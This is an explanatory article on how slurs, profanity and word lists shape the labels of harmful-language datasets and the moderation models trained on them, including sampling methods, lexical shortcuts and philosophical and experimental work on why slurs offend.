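# How slurs, profanity and other offensive words shape harmful-language labels and the models trained on them

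## Offensive words, harmful labels and how one comes to stand for the other

Harmful-language detection is the automatic sorting of written messages into harmful and harmless. Social media platforms, news sites and online games rely on it because people post far more text than human moderators can read. Most detection systems learn from labelled datasets, in which each message is marked as harmful or harmless. These datasets range from about a thousand messages to several million. A *harmful label* is any label that marks a message as harmful, such as "hateful", "toxic" or "offensive".

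Swear words and slurs are common in abuse, so they help people and machines to find it. They also appear in banter between friends and in news reports about racism, and plenty of abuse contains none. A dataset whose labels follow the words too closely can teach a model to react to the words instead of the harm. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that this one cause explains two old complaints about moderation, that systems silence harmless speech from some communities and that they miss abuse aimed at those same communities. They concede that the single cause is partly an inference, because the evidence for the two complaints comes largely from different populations. To show that the weakness persists, they tested five open systems, including two recent *guard models* (language models trained to judge whether text is safe or harmful),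 in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless look-alikes.

### From messages to a model

To make a labelled dataset, researchers gather texts, write rules for what counts as harmful, ask *annotators* (people who read and label each text) to apply the rules, and combine the answers. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 such datasets in 36 languages and found that practice differs at every step. For 73 datasets, researchers searched for texts by keyword or hashtag. For others, they collected whatever was posted on certain pages or by certain users. Seventy datasets draw on Twitter, now X. Twenty-three datasets have no reported definition of hate speech, and 71 borrow an earlier one.

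Most datasets have several annotators per text, and 48 settle differences by simple majority. If two of three annotators call a message hateful, it is labelled hateful, and the label doesn't show that the third annotator disagreed. Nine datasets exclude texts on which annotators disagreed, which removes many of the hard cases. Language models now do some of this labelling too, often with only a written definition to go on. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, point out that such a model also applies a concept of "toxic" learned from its training data.

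Developers then use the finished dataset to train a detection model, or classifier, which gives each text a score. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the scores come close to the labels. The training data includes the labels but not the annotators' reasons for them, so the classifier can rely on any feature that separates texts labeled harmful from the rest.

### Kinds of offensive word

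A *lexical cue* is a word or fixed phrase whose presence sways a judgement about a text. The most familiar kind is *profanity*, swear words that name no social group, such as "damn". A *slur* is a derogatory word for members of a social group, such as "f****t" for gay men. An *identity term*, such as "gay" or "Muslim", names a group neutrally, but it can still become a lexical cue if people attacking the group use it often enough in the texts that researchers collect.

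Some words are hateful mainly within one community, platform or topic. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of "skypes", which some users of the forum 4chan adopted as a stand-in for a slur against Jews. Elsewhere, the word refers to the video-call service. A general word list that omits such a *domain-specific hateful term* misses the abuse, but adding the term would also flag harmless messages about video calls.

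Philosophers disagree about whether a slur's contempt lies in its meaning or in the act of using it, but people can say a slur without expressing contempt. In *reclaimed use*, members of the targeted group use the slur among themselves, for example to show solidarity. In a *mention*, someone quotes or discusses the slur without applying it to anyone.

### Offensive, abusive and hateful text

Researchers often use "offensive", "abusive" and "hateful" interchangeably. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, compared existing definitions and found that those of offensive language focus on the words themselves and how the receiver feels, while those of abusive language imply an intention to hurt. They add that abuse must have a target. "This damn printer" might offend somebody, but it isn't abusive because it targets nobody. Hateful text attacks people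 for belonging to a group defined by, say, religion or ethnicity, so a cruel remark about a colleague's laziness is abusive but not hateful. Cyberbullying, according to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), involves repeated attacks on a victim who cannot fight back.

Datasets do not follow these distinctions. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, found that insults and humiliation count as "offensive language" in one dataset and "hate speech" in several others. Even a single tweet's label can depend on which definition is used. OLID, a widely used set of 14,100 English tweets, includes one whose author apologises and then exclaims that a woman is "damn" attractive. It is labelled "offensive", in line with OLID's definition, which covers any profanity. Among the definitions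 that Casanova and colleagues compiled, the one for a well-known Twitter hate-speech dataset would exclude the tweet because it requires an attack on an identity group. A third definition, for the Jigsaw collection of online comments, covers comments rude enough to make someone leave a discussion, and reasonable annotators could disagree about whether this tweet qualifies.

Some definitions make the label depend on whether offensive words appear. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, includes prompts that define "neutral" text as containing no bad language. Under this definition, a tweet with one cheerful swear word cannot be neutral, whatever its author meant. A model that reacts to the swear word is doing the task as defined, so any fault lies with the definition.

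### Where the word and the harm part

Once the label concerns harm to people, whether a text contains an offensive word is a separate question from whether it is harmful. The answers can combine in four ways, shown below with invented examples.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive word present** | Explicit abuse: "Nobody wants you f****ts on this street." | Harmless text with an offensive word: "That was a damn good concert." |
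| **Offensive word absent** | Implicit hate: "A family of *them* moved in. Lock up your bikes." | Ordinary text: "The bus leaves at nine." |

A word list works well for the top-left and bottom-right cells, where offensive words and harm are either both present or both absent. In the other two cells, it flags harmless text because it contains an offensive word, or misses harmful text because it contains none. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, call these two problems two sides of the same coin.

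The left-hand column draws on Waseem and colleagues, who sorted abuse by whether it targets a particular person or a group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. Explicit abuse is unambiguous in its potential to be abusive, and slurs are their standard example. Implicit abuse is obscured by sarcasm, ambiguous terms or polite vocabulary. One of their examples is a comment praising a beauty-pageant contestant's intelligence, which seems kind to a reader who doesn't know she had just fumbled a question. They thought dictionaries might be suited to detecting explicit abuse, but cautioned that words should not be the only criterion, because even abusive terms have other uses.

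Researchers draw the line between explicit and implicit abuse in different places. Caselli and colleagues reread the OLID tweets and judged 2,927 of them abusive, 798 of those (about a quarter) implicitly. Yin and Zubiaga checked the same 2,927 tweets against a list of 1,830 slurs and swear words and found no match in 2,163, which would make about three-quarters implicit. Much of the gap probably comes from open insults that lists of slurs and profanity leave out, such as calling someone a sociopath, which Caselli and colleagues treat as explicit. In the strict sense, *implicit hate* is hateful text with no slur, profanity or open insult, and a word list alone cannot measure how common it is.

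### Ten messages and a one-word filter

Suppose a moderator installs the crudest possible filter, which flags every message containing "damn". Ten invented messages arrive, four of them harmful.

| Message | Harmful? | Flagged? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Damn immigrants, go back where you came from." | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| "Nobody likes you, you damn waste of space." | Yes | Yes | Correct |
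| "Every damn one of those people is a thief." | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| "That was a damn good film." | No | Yes | False positive |
| "Damn, I left my keys at work." | No | Yes | False positive |
| "Her sort should stay in the kitchen." | Yes | No | False negative |
| "My gay neighbours have adopted a puppy." | No | No | Correct |
| "Does anyone have the notes from Monday?" | No | No | Correct |
| "Happy birthday, Grandad!" | No | No | Correct |
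| "Kick-off is at eight." | No | No | Correct |

A *false positive* is a harmless message that the filter flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful one that it lets through. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here three of five, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, here three of four, or 75%. Raising one tends to lower the other. If the filter looked for a rare and vicious slur instead of "damn", precision would probably rise and recall would fall sharply, because most abuse does not contain that slur. The filter loses precision when it flags harmless text that contains an offensive word, and it loses recall when it misses implicit hate.

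The same arithmetic applies to real data. Caselli and colleagues built a filter from 861 strongly offensive words and ran it on OLID's 860 test tweets. Measured against the original "offensive" labels, it had 63% precision and 56% recall. Against their own "abusive" labels for the same tweets, it had 43% precision and 52% recall. These rates imply that the filter flagged about 213 tweets, of which about 134 were labelled offensive and 92 abusive. About 42 tweets changed from true positives to false positives because the new labels marked whether a tweet attacked someone.

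### When relying on a word becomes an error

In the toy set, three of the five messages with "damn" are harmful, compared with one of the five without it. A message with the word is therefore three times as likely to be harmful. A sensible person would give the word some weight, so it is fair to ask what is wrong with a model that does the same.

Statistics alone cannot show which correlations between words and labels are dangerous, so someone who understands the task has to decide. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviews that include the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews, "pizza" only because these reviewers like pizza. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. Eisenstein was responding to a 2021 proposal by Matt Gardner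 and colleagues, who held that every correlation between a single word and a label is *spurious* because context can always reverse the word's effect. Eisenstein argues that this is too broad, since nearly every word will correlate with some label.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) offers a way to decide using two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that, in a text with both the word and the label, replacing the word with another that fits would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the word to a text that has neither the word nor the label would produce the label. Both depend on the surrounding text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many contexts.

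For a label that means "hateful", an identity term should score low on both necessity and sufficiency. Replacing "gay" in the message about the puppy doesn't change the label, and a good model would ignore the word there. "Damn" scores little higher, since the attack on immigrants is still an attack without it and "Happy damn birthday, Grandad!" is still a birthday greeting. A slur can be necessary, because in a message that consists of "you're a" and a slur, replacing the slur with "plumber" removes the hate. But it is not sufficient, because reclaimed uses and mentions contain it too. A model *should* rely on such a word, and by Joshi and colleagues' account it goes wrong when it ignores the other things that the label depends on. With a slur, these include who is speaking, to whom, and whether the word is applied to anyone. Their own experiments concerned a different task, judging whether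 one sentence follows from or contradicts another, where "not" was the word that could be necessary but not sufficient, but the same reasoning applies to slurs.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of failure *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, an image classifier that seems to recognise cows fails when shown a cow on a beach, because it was relying on the grass. A system that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, partly from a metal token visible in the image, and combined that with each hospital's pneumonia rate. Ordinary testing misses such rules because researchers usually split one collection at random, train on one part and test on the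 other. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, a classifier that relies on grass will pass the test. Only a test set that differs systematically from the training data can expose the shortcut.

The kind of shortcut that matters for moderation is a *lexical shortcut*, a learned rule that predicts the label from words and fails when the words don't match the meaning. A strong correlation in a dataset does not prove that a model trained on it has learned a lexical shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a word pattern that raised the odds of one label tenfold in a large collection of sentence pairs. They then edited the pattern out of individual examples while keeping the meaning, and found that neither of the two models they had trained on the collection depended on it.

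Offensive words need a similar check, which can use a *contrast pair*, two texts that share an offensive word or other surface form but deserve different labels. Sabadin and colleagues reproduce one from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences: "What is it with you f***ing women?" and "That's a great f***ing idea." A model that judges by the swear word alone will give both sentences the same label, so it will get one wrong.

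## Choosing the texts: word lists and what they put into a dataset

Only a small share of online posts are abusive. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) put the share at between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the kind of abuse. Yin and Zubiaga put offensive language at under 3% of social media content. A researcher who labels 10,000 random tweets might therefore find anywhere from 10 to 300 abusive examples.

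Hateful tweets are also expensive to find when they are rare. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) paid about $5,000 to have three people label each of 9,667 tweets, or 52 cents a tweet. At that price, finding each hateful tweet costs about $52 if one tweet in a hundred is hateful, but less than $4 if one in seven is.

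Wang and colleagues count seven datasets with millions of entries. For six of them, researchers avoided the expense of annotation by taking every comment from a platform and using the platform's moderation decisions as labels. Most other researchers have to choose which texts to label, and searching with a list of offensive words is a cheap way to do so.

### Three word lists

The Sentinel Project launched *Hatebase* in March 2013 to detect the early stages of genocide. Volunteers classified hateful words and logged "sightings" of them by location, and developers could connect their own software to the collection. It grew to cover more than 95 languages, according to Hatebase's *The Platform*. In 2022, Hatebase retired the service and deleted its user data, but left the website up as an archive to browse. Researchers still use the words, though they are unlikely to include slurs that spread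 after 2022. Yin and Zubiaga used 1,532 slurs from Hatebase, and Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) used 2,589 entries in *HALTT*.

No Swearing is an online dictionary of profanity. Yin and Zubiaga took 298 words from it after removing those that Hatebase lists as slurs. Copies of the dictionary also circulate in software projects. One of them, Apache's *swear words*, contains only the words, with no definitions or notes on when they offend.

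HurtLex began as a list of more than a thousand Italian "words to hurt" that the linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance. He sorted them into 17 categories, including ethnic slurs, animals and words about crime. Bassignana, Basile and Patti (2018), in *Hurtlex*, reduced the list to 1,072 distinct entries and translated them, partly by machine, into 53 languages. They had to decide which senses of each word to translate. One Italian word, for example, can mean fennel, a station on the Rome metro or, as a slur, a gay man.

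Two experts sorted 200 such senses as offensive, neutral or not offensive, and agreed on 87.6% of them. The team then split the neutral class into words that insult only by metaphor and words that are negative without being insults. Two other experts used the finer scheme and agreed on only 61%. HurtLex therefore comes in a conservative version, limited to offensive senses, and an inclusive version that adds those two doubtful classes. The University of Turin still offers it for download, and Franzese and colleagues took 8,228 entries from it.

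A broad word list also collects many texts that aren't hateful. When Bassignana and colleagues matched HurtLex against about 6,000 Italian tweets on immigration and minorities, they found words about crime and immoral behaviour far more often than ethnic slurs (45% against 7%). "Terrorism" and "thief" became rarer as the tweets became more hateful or aggressive. Searching with those words would collect a lot of news and political argument.

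### From a list to a sample

The simplest method is to find every post that contains a listed word, then pick as many at random as the budget allows. The resulting dataset contains no hateful posts without a listed word. Thomas Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter with Hatebase terms for their 2017 dataset, and Yin and Zubiaga counted a listed word in 99% of its tweets. Only 22 of its 1,430 hateful tweets lack one.

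The search also found little hate. Annotators labelled fewer than 6% of those tweets hateful and 77% offensive. Yin and Zubiaga's explanation is that abuse depends less on particular words than offensive language in general does, so searching by word finds more swearing than abuse.

Founta and colleagues combined a random sample of tweets with negative tweets that contained words from offensive-word lists. Over eleven days in spring 2017 they collected 32 million tweets, the 1% of traffic that Twitter made available. They removed spam, tweets in other languages and retweets with no new text. For each remaining tweet, they counted the words listed in Hatebase or No Swearing and used a program to score how positive or negative it was. Tweets with a strongly negative score (below −0.7) and at least one listed word went into a "boosted" set. The final 80,000 tweets were 87.5% random and 12.5%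 boosted.

A later version has about 100,000 tweets, of which *HateCheck* (2020) reports that 5% are labelled hateful, 27% abusive, 14% spam and 54% normal. The published sampling method doesn't explain such a high share of harmful tweets. Even if every boosted tweet were harmful, along with 3% of the random ones, the total would be about 15%, less than half of the 32% labelled hateful or abusive. Founta and colleagues told Rahman's team that they had added another 20,000 tweets after publication, and these may have contained a higher share of abuse. Annotators may also have counted casual swearing as abusive.

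Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) built OLID, the dataset presented in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, by searching for phrases and topics that are not offensive in themselves. They tried nine searches on 300 tweets and dropped those that found the least offensive content, including "they are", for which only 5.9% of the tweets were offensive. They kept "he is", although it also found few offensive tweets, so that "she is" would not appear without its counterpart. Half of the final tweets came from political searches such as "MAGA", "liberals" and "gun control".

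The team aimed for about 30% offensive tweets and got 33%. The share varied by search, from 21% for "you are" to 38% for "liberals" and 59% for tweets that Twitter had flagged as unsafe. That last search may have brought offensive words back in, if Twitter's filter relied on them.

Yin and Zubiaga's counts let readers compare the three methods. The *listed-word share* is the proportion of a dataset's texts that contain a listed word, here any word from Hatebase or No Swearing.

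| Dataset | How researchers chose the tweets | Listed-word share | Hateful or abusive tweets with no listed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Search for slurs | 99% | 2% of hateful tweets |
| Founta | Random sample plus matches | 32% | 46% of hateful tweets |
| OLID | Search for neutral phrases and topics | 15% | 74% of abusive tweets |

Researchers who searched less directly for offensive words found more harmful tweets that contained none. The sampling method can't explain all of the difference, because the last column includes open insults that the lists omit, and definitions differ between the datasets.

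Rahman and colleagues did without a word list altogether. They borrowed a technique called *pooling* from research on search engines, where evaluators let several different systems nominate documents for people to judge. It works like this:

1. Collect a large random sample of tweets.
2. Train five kinds of classifier on each of five earlier hate-speech datasets, which gives 25 classifiers.
3. Have every classifier score every tweet for hatefulness.
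4. Put a tweet in the pool if any one classifier scores it above a chosen threshold.
5. Draw tweets from the pool at random until the annotation budget runs out.

Choosing only the highest-scoring tweets gave a narrower range of hate, so the last step is random. A lower threshold adds variety but brings in more harmless tweets. After discarding 274 tweets with inconsistent answers, the team had 4,725, of which 14.1% were hateful, compared with about 5% in Founta's dataset.

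Rahman and colleagues measured *relative coverage* by dividing the number of hateful tweets without a listed word by the number with one. It was 14.6% for their dataset and 10.4% for Founta's. Tweets without a listed word therefore made up about 13% of all hateful tweets in Rahman's dataset and 9% in Founta's, a modest gain. The gain in efficiency was larger, with about 18 such tweets found per thousand labelled in Rahman's dataset, compared with about five in Founta's.

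The 9% is hard to reconcile with the 46% in the table, since both figures describe hateful tweets in Founta's dataset and both teams used Hatebase and No Swearing. The teams may have used different versions of the lists or matched plurals and other word forms differently. A figure for hate "without listed words" means little unless it is reported with the list and the matching rule.

Pooling also left many offensive words in the sample. Rahman's team found a listed word in 67% of the 946 tweets they set aside for testing. Researchers had built at least four of the five earlier datasets by keyword search, so the classifiers had probably learned to favour the same vocabulary. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on earlier data as an important limitation.

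They also tried *active learning*, which needs no earlier dataset. A classifier learns from a handful of labelled tweets, picks the next one for a person to label, then retrains with the new label and repeats the process. The most successful version always picked the tweet that the classifier scored as most likely to be hateful. Starting from five hateful and five harmless examples, it found about 80% of the hateful tweets after people had labelled half the collection.

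However, the collection consisted of tweets that pooling had already selected, so the experiment shows that active learning can save labour, but not that it finds kinds of hate that pooling misses. Rahman and colleagues expect active learning to do better on a full random sample. The examples it starts with could still steer the search towards particular words.

### When "football" predicts abuse

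Searching by topic avoids the narrow vocabulary of a slur list, but it can turn harmless words into cues for abuse. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) found an example in a widely used set of about 16,000 tweets collected by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy. Waseem and Hovy had searched for terms likely to accompany racism and sexism, and their results included many tweets about whether women should commentate on football.

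Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the dataset by their *pointwise mutual information* with the abuse label, which is high when a word and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. The top four words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In Founta's dataset, the top ten were nearly all slurs and profanity.

They then trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy data and gave it 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% as abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and judged that at most 5% were.

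In another experiment, they deleted 25 topic words from the dataset before training and testing. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting the 17 original search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Both sets of words were a tiny part of the vocabulary, and the researchers expected that more biased words remained.

Authorship was also a problem in the Waseem and Hovy data. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by learning the habits of three people. A classifier trained on this data scored between 53 and 62 when tested on five other datasets.

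An advantage of topic searches is that they seem to collect more implicit abuse. In six datasets, Wiegand and colleagues measured what share of the abusive posts contain a word from a lexicon of abusive words. It was 65% to 77% in the three datasets that began with something close to a random sample, and 33% to 51% in the three built around chosen topics or pages. The posts also come from different websites, which could explain part of the gap.

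High scores on such data may reflect lexical shortcuts, such as recognising a sexist tweet about a commentator only by the word "commentator". Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain the suspect words, as most of these tweets will be harmless. They warn that this would not fully repair the Waseem and Hovy data, which has other biased words too. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) later argued in *Implicitly abusive language* that existing datasets make implicit abuse difficult to learn, and proposed studying its subtypes separately.

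### Lists for particular communities

General word lists miss many domain-specific hateful terms. Researchers can instead collect posts from places where hate is likely, such as certain Facebook pages or forums. Wang and colleagues found this approach in 26 of their 135 datasets. Researchers can also build a word list from a community's own posts.

*Hate is not Binary* (2017) took the second route. It studied Gamergate, a harassment campaign that mainly targeted women in the video-game world. The researchers began by searching for the hashtag #GamerGate in a 1% sample of public tweets from June to August 2016. They added other hashtags that appeared in the same tweets and updated the list daily. They checked the list manually and confirmed that it included a number of abusive words and slogans. They collected 650,000 Gamergate tweets, plus a million random ones for comparison.

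A list grown this way can pick up slogans that no dictionary contains. But a term's appearance in the same tweet as #GamerGate is weak evidence of abuse. In the Waseem and Hovy data, where "gamergate" was also a search term, Wiegand and colleagues found that the word was associated with non-abusive tweets.

Other researchers write a separate list for each target. In *Detecting Misogyny and Xenophobia in Spanish Tweets Using Language Technologies*, Plaza-del-Arco, Molina-González and colleagues (2020) used lists of 183 words hateful towards women, 44 hateful towards immigrants and 279 general insults. A fourth list had 250 words for immigrants' nationalities. These are identity terms, so a search for them will return plenty of ordinary conversation about people from those countries.

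Different parts of a general word list matter for different targets. HurtLex's words for female genitalia were absent from the Italian tweets about immigration, and its words about prostitution were rare. But both categories were among the most useful to a team whose system came first in English and Spanish in a 2018 competition on detecting misogyny.

Antisemitic posts can be abusive without containing slurs. In a set of 3,438 posts that William Warner and Julia Hirschberg published in 2012, Wiegand and colleagues found that "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the words that best predicted abuse, because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. Nearly 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. Adding "Hollywood" to a search list might find some of these posts, but it would also bring in a lot of film news.

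Extremist forums offer far more text. The ExtremeBB database has about 50 million posts from such forums, dating from 2001 to 2024. Researchers can use it to study a community's vocabulary, but the posts have no labels, so annotators must label them before researchers can train a classifier on them in the usual way.

### Harmless words that gain a hateful sense

Franzese and colleagues used ExtremeBB to build HALTT, a lexicon of everyday words that have gained a derogatory sense while keeping their old one. "Snowflake", for example, still means a crystal of snow but is also an insult for someone who takes offence easily. The team merged nine existing word lists, including HurtLex and Hatebase, and narrowed them down in stages.

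| Step | Terms left |
|---|---|
| Merge nine word lists | 21,263 |
| Keep singular forms of at least four letters with a structured entry in Wiktionary, the online dictionary | 6,696 |
| Require a derogatory sense, a neutral sense and moderate use in both old and modern texts | 2,503 |
| Have a language model check the definitions with the word hidden | 522 |
| Have two language models judge each word by the standards of two periods | 23 |
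| Check by hand | 19 |

The old texts were about 50 million American newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964, and the modern ones came from ExtremeBB and six smaller collections. A word had to occur at least four times in each period and no more than 100,000 times overall.

In the fourth step, Franzese and colleagues hid the word from the model because language models tend to classify a term by its current reputation. When they also supplied example quotations, the model kept 2,427 terms, nearly all of them.

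In the fifth step, two of Google's Gemini models played an early-twentieth-century linguist and a modern one. The team kept words that only one of the two linguists called hateful. Two runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words, and runs of different models on about 5%. The team therefore ran each model ten times, pooled its answers and kept the 23 words that both models had produced. They then removed four by hand, including "troll" and "yahoo".

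As a check, Franzese and colleagues picked five words in advance that they knew had shifted, and all five survived. This is weaker support than it looks, because the instructions for the early-twentieth-century linguist gave "snowflake", one of the five, as an example of a word not to count as offensive.

All 19 words moved from harmless to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues found no words that had moved the other way, as slurs can when they are reclaimed. They attribute this to their sources, since old newspapers seldom printed slurs.

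Nineteen words are too few to build a dataset from, and most of their everyday uses are harmless. Franzese and colleagues suggest using the words to test moderation systems instead, for example by checking whether a system flags "curry", which is also an ethnic slur, in a message about dinner.

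## Writing label rules: is the word itself the harm?

After choosing their texts, researchers write rules for annotators. The simplest rule for slurs would be to label every text that contains one as hateful. This rule is correct if printing a slur is harmful in itself, because then even a news report that quotes one is harmful. But if the harm lies in what a speaker does with the word, the rule mislabels many texts.

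Most philosophical work on slurs dates from this century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* divides explanations of why slurs offend into two groups. According to *content theories*, a slur offends because of something it expresses, such as contempt for a group. According to *deflationary theories*, slurs express nothing derogatory and offend for some other reason.

### Where the offence comes from

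In 2013, Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed a deflationary theory of slurs. They argued that slurs are prohibited words, and that people take offence because the speaker has broken the prohibition. Bianchi, Cepollaro and Sulpizio (2018) explain in *That's what he said* that, under this theory, someone who repeats another person's slur when reporting their speech breaks the prohibition again and is always responsible for the offence.

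In Christopher Hom's 2008 theory, contempt is part of a slur's literal meaning. To call someone by a slur is, roughly, to claim that the person deserves to be judged badly for belonging to the targeted group. Nobody deserves that, so the claim is always false. A speaker who denies the claim or asks whether it is true hasn't made it. Hom accepts that many people recoil from a slur even in a question or a quotation. *Slurs and Negation* (Carrus and Panzeri, 2016) explains that he calls this reaction "squeamishness" and distinguishes it from real derogation.

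Other content theorists separate the contempt from the literal meaning. On their account, "Leo is a f****t" literally states that Leo is gay and also conveys contempt for gay men. Philippe Schlenker treats the contempt as a *presupposition*, something the speaker takes for granted, as "John stopped smoking" presupposes that John used to smoke. Christopher Potts and Timothy Williamson treat it as a *conventional implicature*, an extra message that a word carries by convention, as "but" suggests a contrast that "and" does not. Both kinds of message remain when the sentence becomes a question. But when someone reports what another person said, a presupposition can belong to the original speaker, while a conventional implicature belongs to the person reporting.

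These theories therefore give different answers about the same sentences.

| Source of the offence | "Is Leo a [slur]?" | "Gianni said that Leo is a [slur]" | The slur as a dictionary entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a prohibition | Offensive | The reporter offends | Offensive |
| Literal meaning | Discomfort, but no derogation | Discomfort, but no derogation | Discomfort, but no derogation |
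| Presupposition | Offensive | Perhaps only Gianni offends | No contempt expressed |
| Conventional implicature | Offensive | The reporter offends | No contempt expressed |

Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, argue against all of these theories, including the one Lepore earlier proposed with Anderson. Their example sentences use "mudblood", an insult in the Harry Potter books for wizards born to non-wizard parents, and they invite readers to try the same sentences with real slurs.

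They first object that content theories give nearly every slur the same meaning apart from the group it names, yet slurs for the same group can differ greatly in severity. They also point out that a speaker can call Hermione a mudblood and add "I love mudbloods!" without contradiction, though the remark still offends. If contempt were part of the word's meaning, the addition should sound as odd as saying that a period is two weeks but not a fortnight.

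Quotation is a harder problem for content theories. The sentence "'Italian' has seven letters" gives no information about Italians, because quoting a word normally removes its meaning from the sentence. But the sentence can still offend if a slur replaces "Italian".

Even words that merely resemble a slur can cause offence. Stojnić and Lepore describe an instructor who told a class that a common Mandarin filler word means "that", then said it aloud. It sounds like an English slur, and students were outraged even though they knew which word was coming. In Australia, Krispy Kreme apologised for an advertisement in which two doughnuts replaced letters in "congratulations" and the result looked like a slur. Nobody had used a prohibited word in either case, so the prohibition theory does not easily explain these cases either. Stojnić and Lepore conclude that the offence attaches to a slur's sound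 and spelling.

In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony replies that the sounds offend because listeners recognise a particular word in them. She thinks this better explains what happens when people mishear or mispronounce a slur, and why a reclaimed slur still offends when someone uses it as a slur.

For label rules, it matters more that neither side has to treat every offence as a wrong. Stojnić and Lepore say that the offence a slur causes can serve teaching, art or politics, and they decline to judge whether the instructor did anything wrong. Their theory gives the bare word more power to offend than any content theory does, but it doesn't support labelling every text that contains a slur as hateful. Conversely, *No Harm Still Foul* offers an account of the wrong in slurring that doesn't depend on its effects, so a slur could be wrong even if it upset nobody.

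Another approach considers who is speaking to whom. *Slurring Individuals* (Carranza-Pinedo, 2023) compares slurs with cruel nicknames, which anthropologists have studied in small communities. In a Gaelic-speaking community that Nancy Dorian described in 1970, close friends could use a nickname that a man would resent from a stranger or a younger person. Tone of voice also mattered. Good intentions did not fully excuse the speaker. Dorian herself used the only name she had ever heard for a man, and learned in his brother-in-law's house that he and his family objected to it.

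Carranza-Pinedo argues that slurs and some nicknames offend because they express dominance over the target. If so, annotators need to know the relationship between speaker and target, and a rule based only on the speaker's intentions will miss some offence. Nicknames are an imperfect guide to slurs, however, because most single out one person and have no history of use against a whole group.

### What readers find offensive

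Most of these arguments rest on the philosophers' own judgments about which sentences offend. Carrus and Panzeri tested such judgments with 132 Italian undergraduates. The students first rated 32 single words from 1 ("not at all offensive") to 7 ("extremely offensive"). Eight were slurs and eight were insults that name no group, such as "idiot". The students then imagined overhearing a sentence containing the word and rated how offensive the speaker had been.

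| How the word appeared | Slurs | Other insults |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.61 | 4.74 |
| In a question | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| After "if" | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| In a report of what someone said | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| In a denial ("Leo is not a ...") | 3.05 | 2.19 |

Students rated a question asking whether Leo is a [slur] almost as offensive as the slur alone. This is a problem for the view that contempt is part of a slur's literal meaning, because a question makes no claim. Hom could answer that the students were rating their own squeamishness about the word, and the ratings can't rule that out because they used a single scale of offensiveness. Slurs were rated less offensive in reports of what someone said, which Carrus and Panzeri take as support for the presupposition theory.

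None of the theories predicted such a low rating for denials. Carrus and Panzeri suspected that some students had read the denial as an objection to the word, so they asked 100 other students to continue sentences such as "Leo is not a f****t". In 33% of the continuations, the student corrected the word ("he is homosexual") or otherwise objected to it, instead of denying that Leo is gay. The three slurs that drew the most objections had rates between 40% and 49%. Reading the denial this way could account for some of the drop in ratings, but Carrus and Panzeri had no explanation for why the ratings for ordinary insults fell even further.

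Carrus and Panzeri's students rated a bare word in one part and a speaker in the other, but never rated the plain statement "Leo is a f****t". *How bad is it to report a slur?* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi, 2019) included that statement in a series of three Italian studies. On average, people found slurs more offensive than other insults when each word appeared alone. In a sentence of the form "X is a P", people found slurs less offensive than when they appeared alone, and other insults more offensive. The researchers suggest that a slur in a sentence also conveys information about which group the person belongs to. Some of the drop that Carrus and Panzeri measured may therefore come simply from putting the word in a sentence.

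In the last of the three studies, Cepollaro and colleagues compared a direct statement with a report of it. The report was offensive, but less so than the statement. They count this difference against the prohibition theory, since the reporter breaks the same prohibition as the original speaker. A defender of the theory could answer that some violations are worse than others, but would then have to explain why reports are among the milder ones.

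Quotation marks make a difference as well. Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2024), in *Slurs in quarantine*, compared a plain statement with three ways of reporting it:

- direct speech: X said: "Y is a [slur]"
- mixed quotation: X said that Y is "a [slur]"
- indirect speech: X said that Y is a [slur]

All three were less offensive than the plain statement, but still offensive. Indirect speech was more offensive than direct speech for slurs, but not for other insults. The researchers hypothesize that people use quotation marks around a slur to distance themselves from it. If so, software that strips punctuation before annotators or models see a text removes evidence about whether the writer is using the slur or mentioning it.

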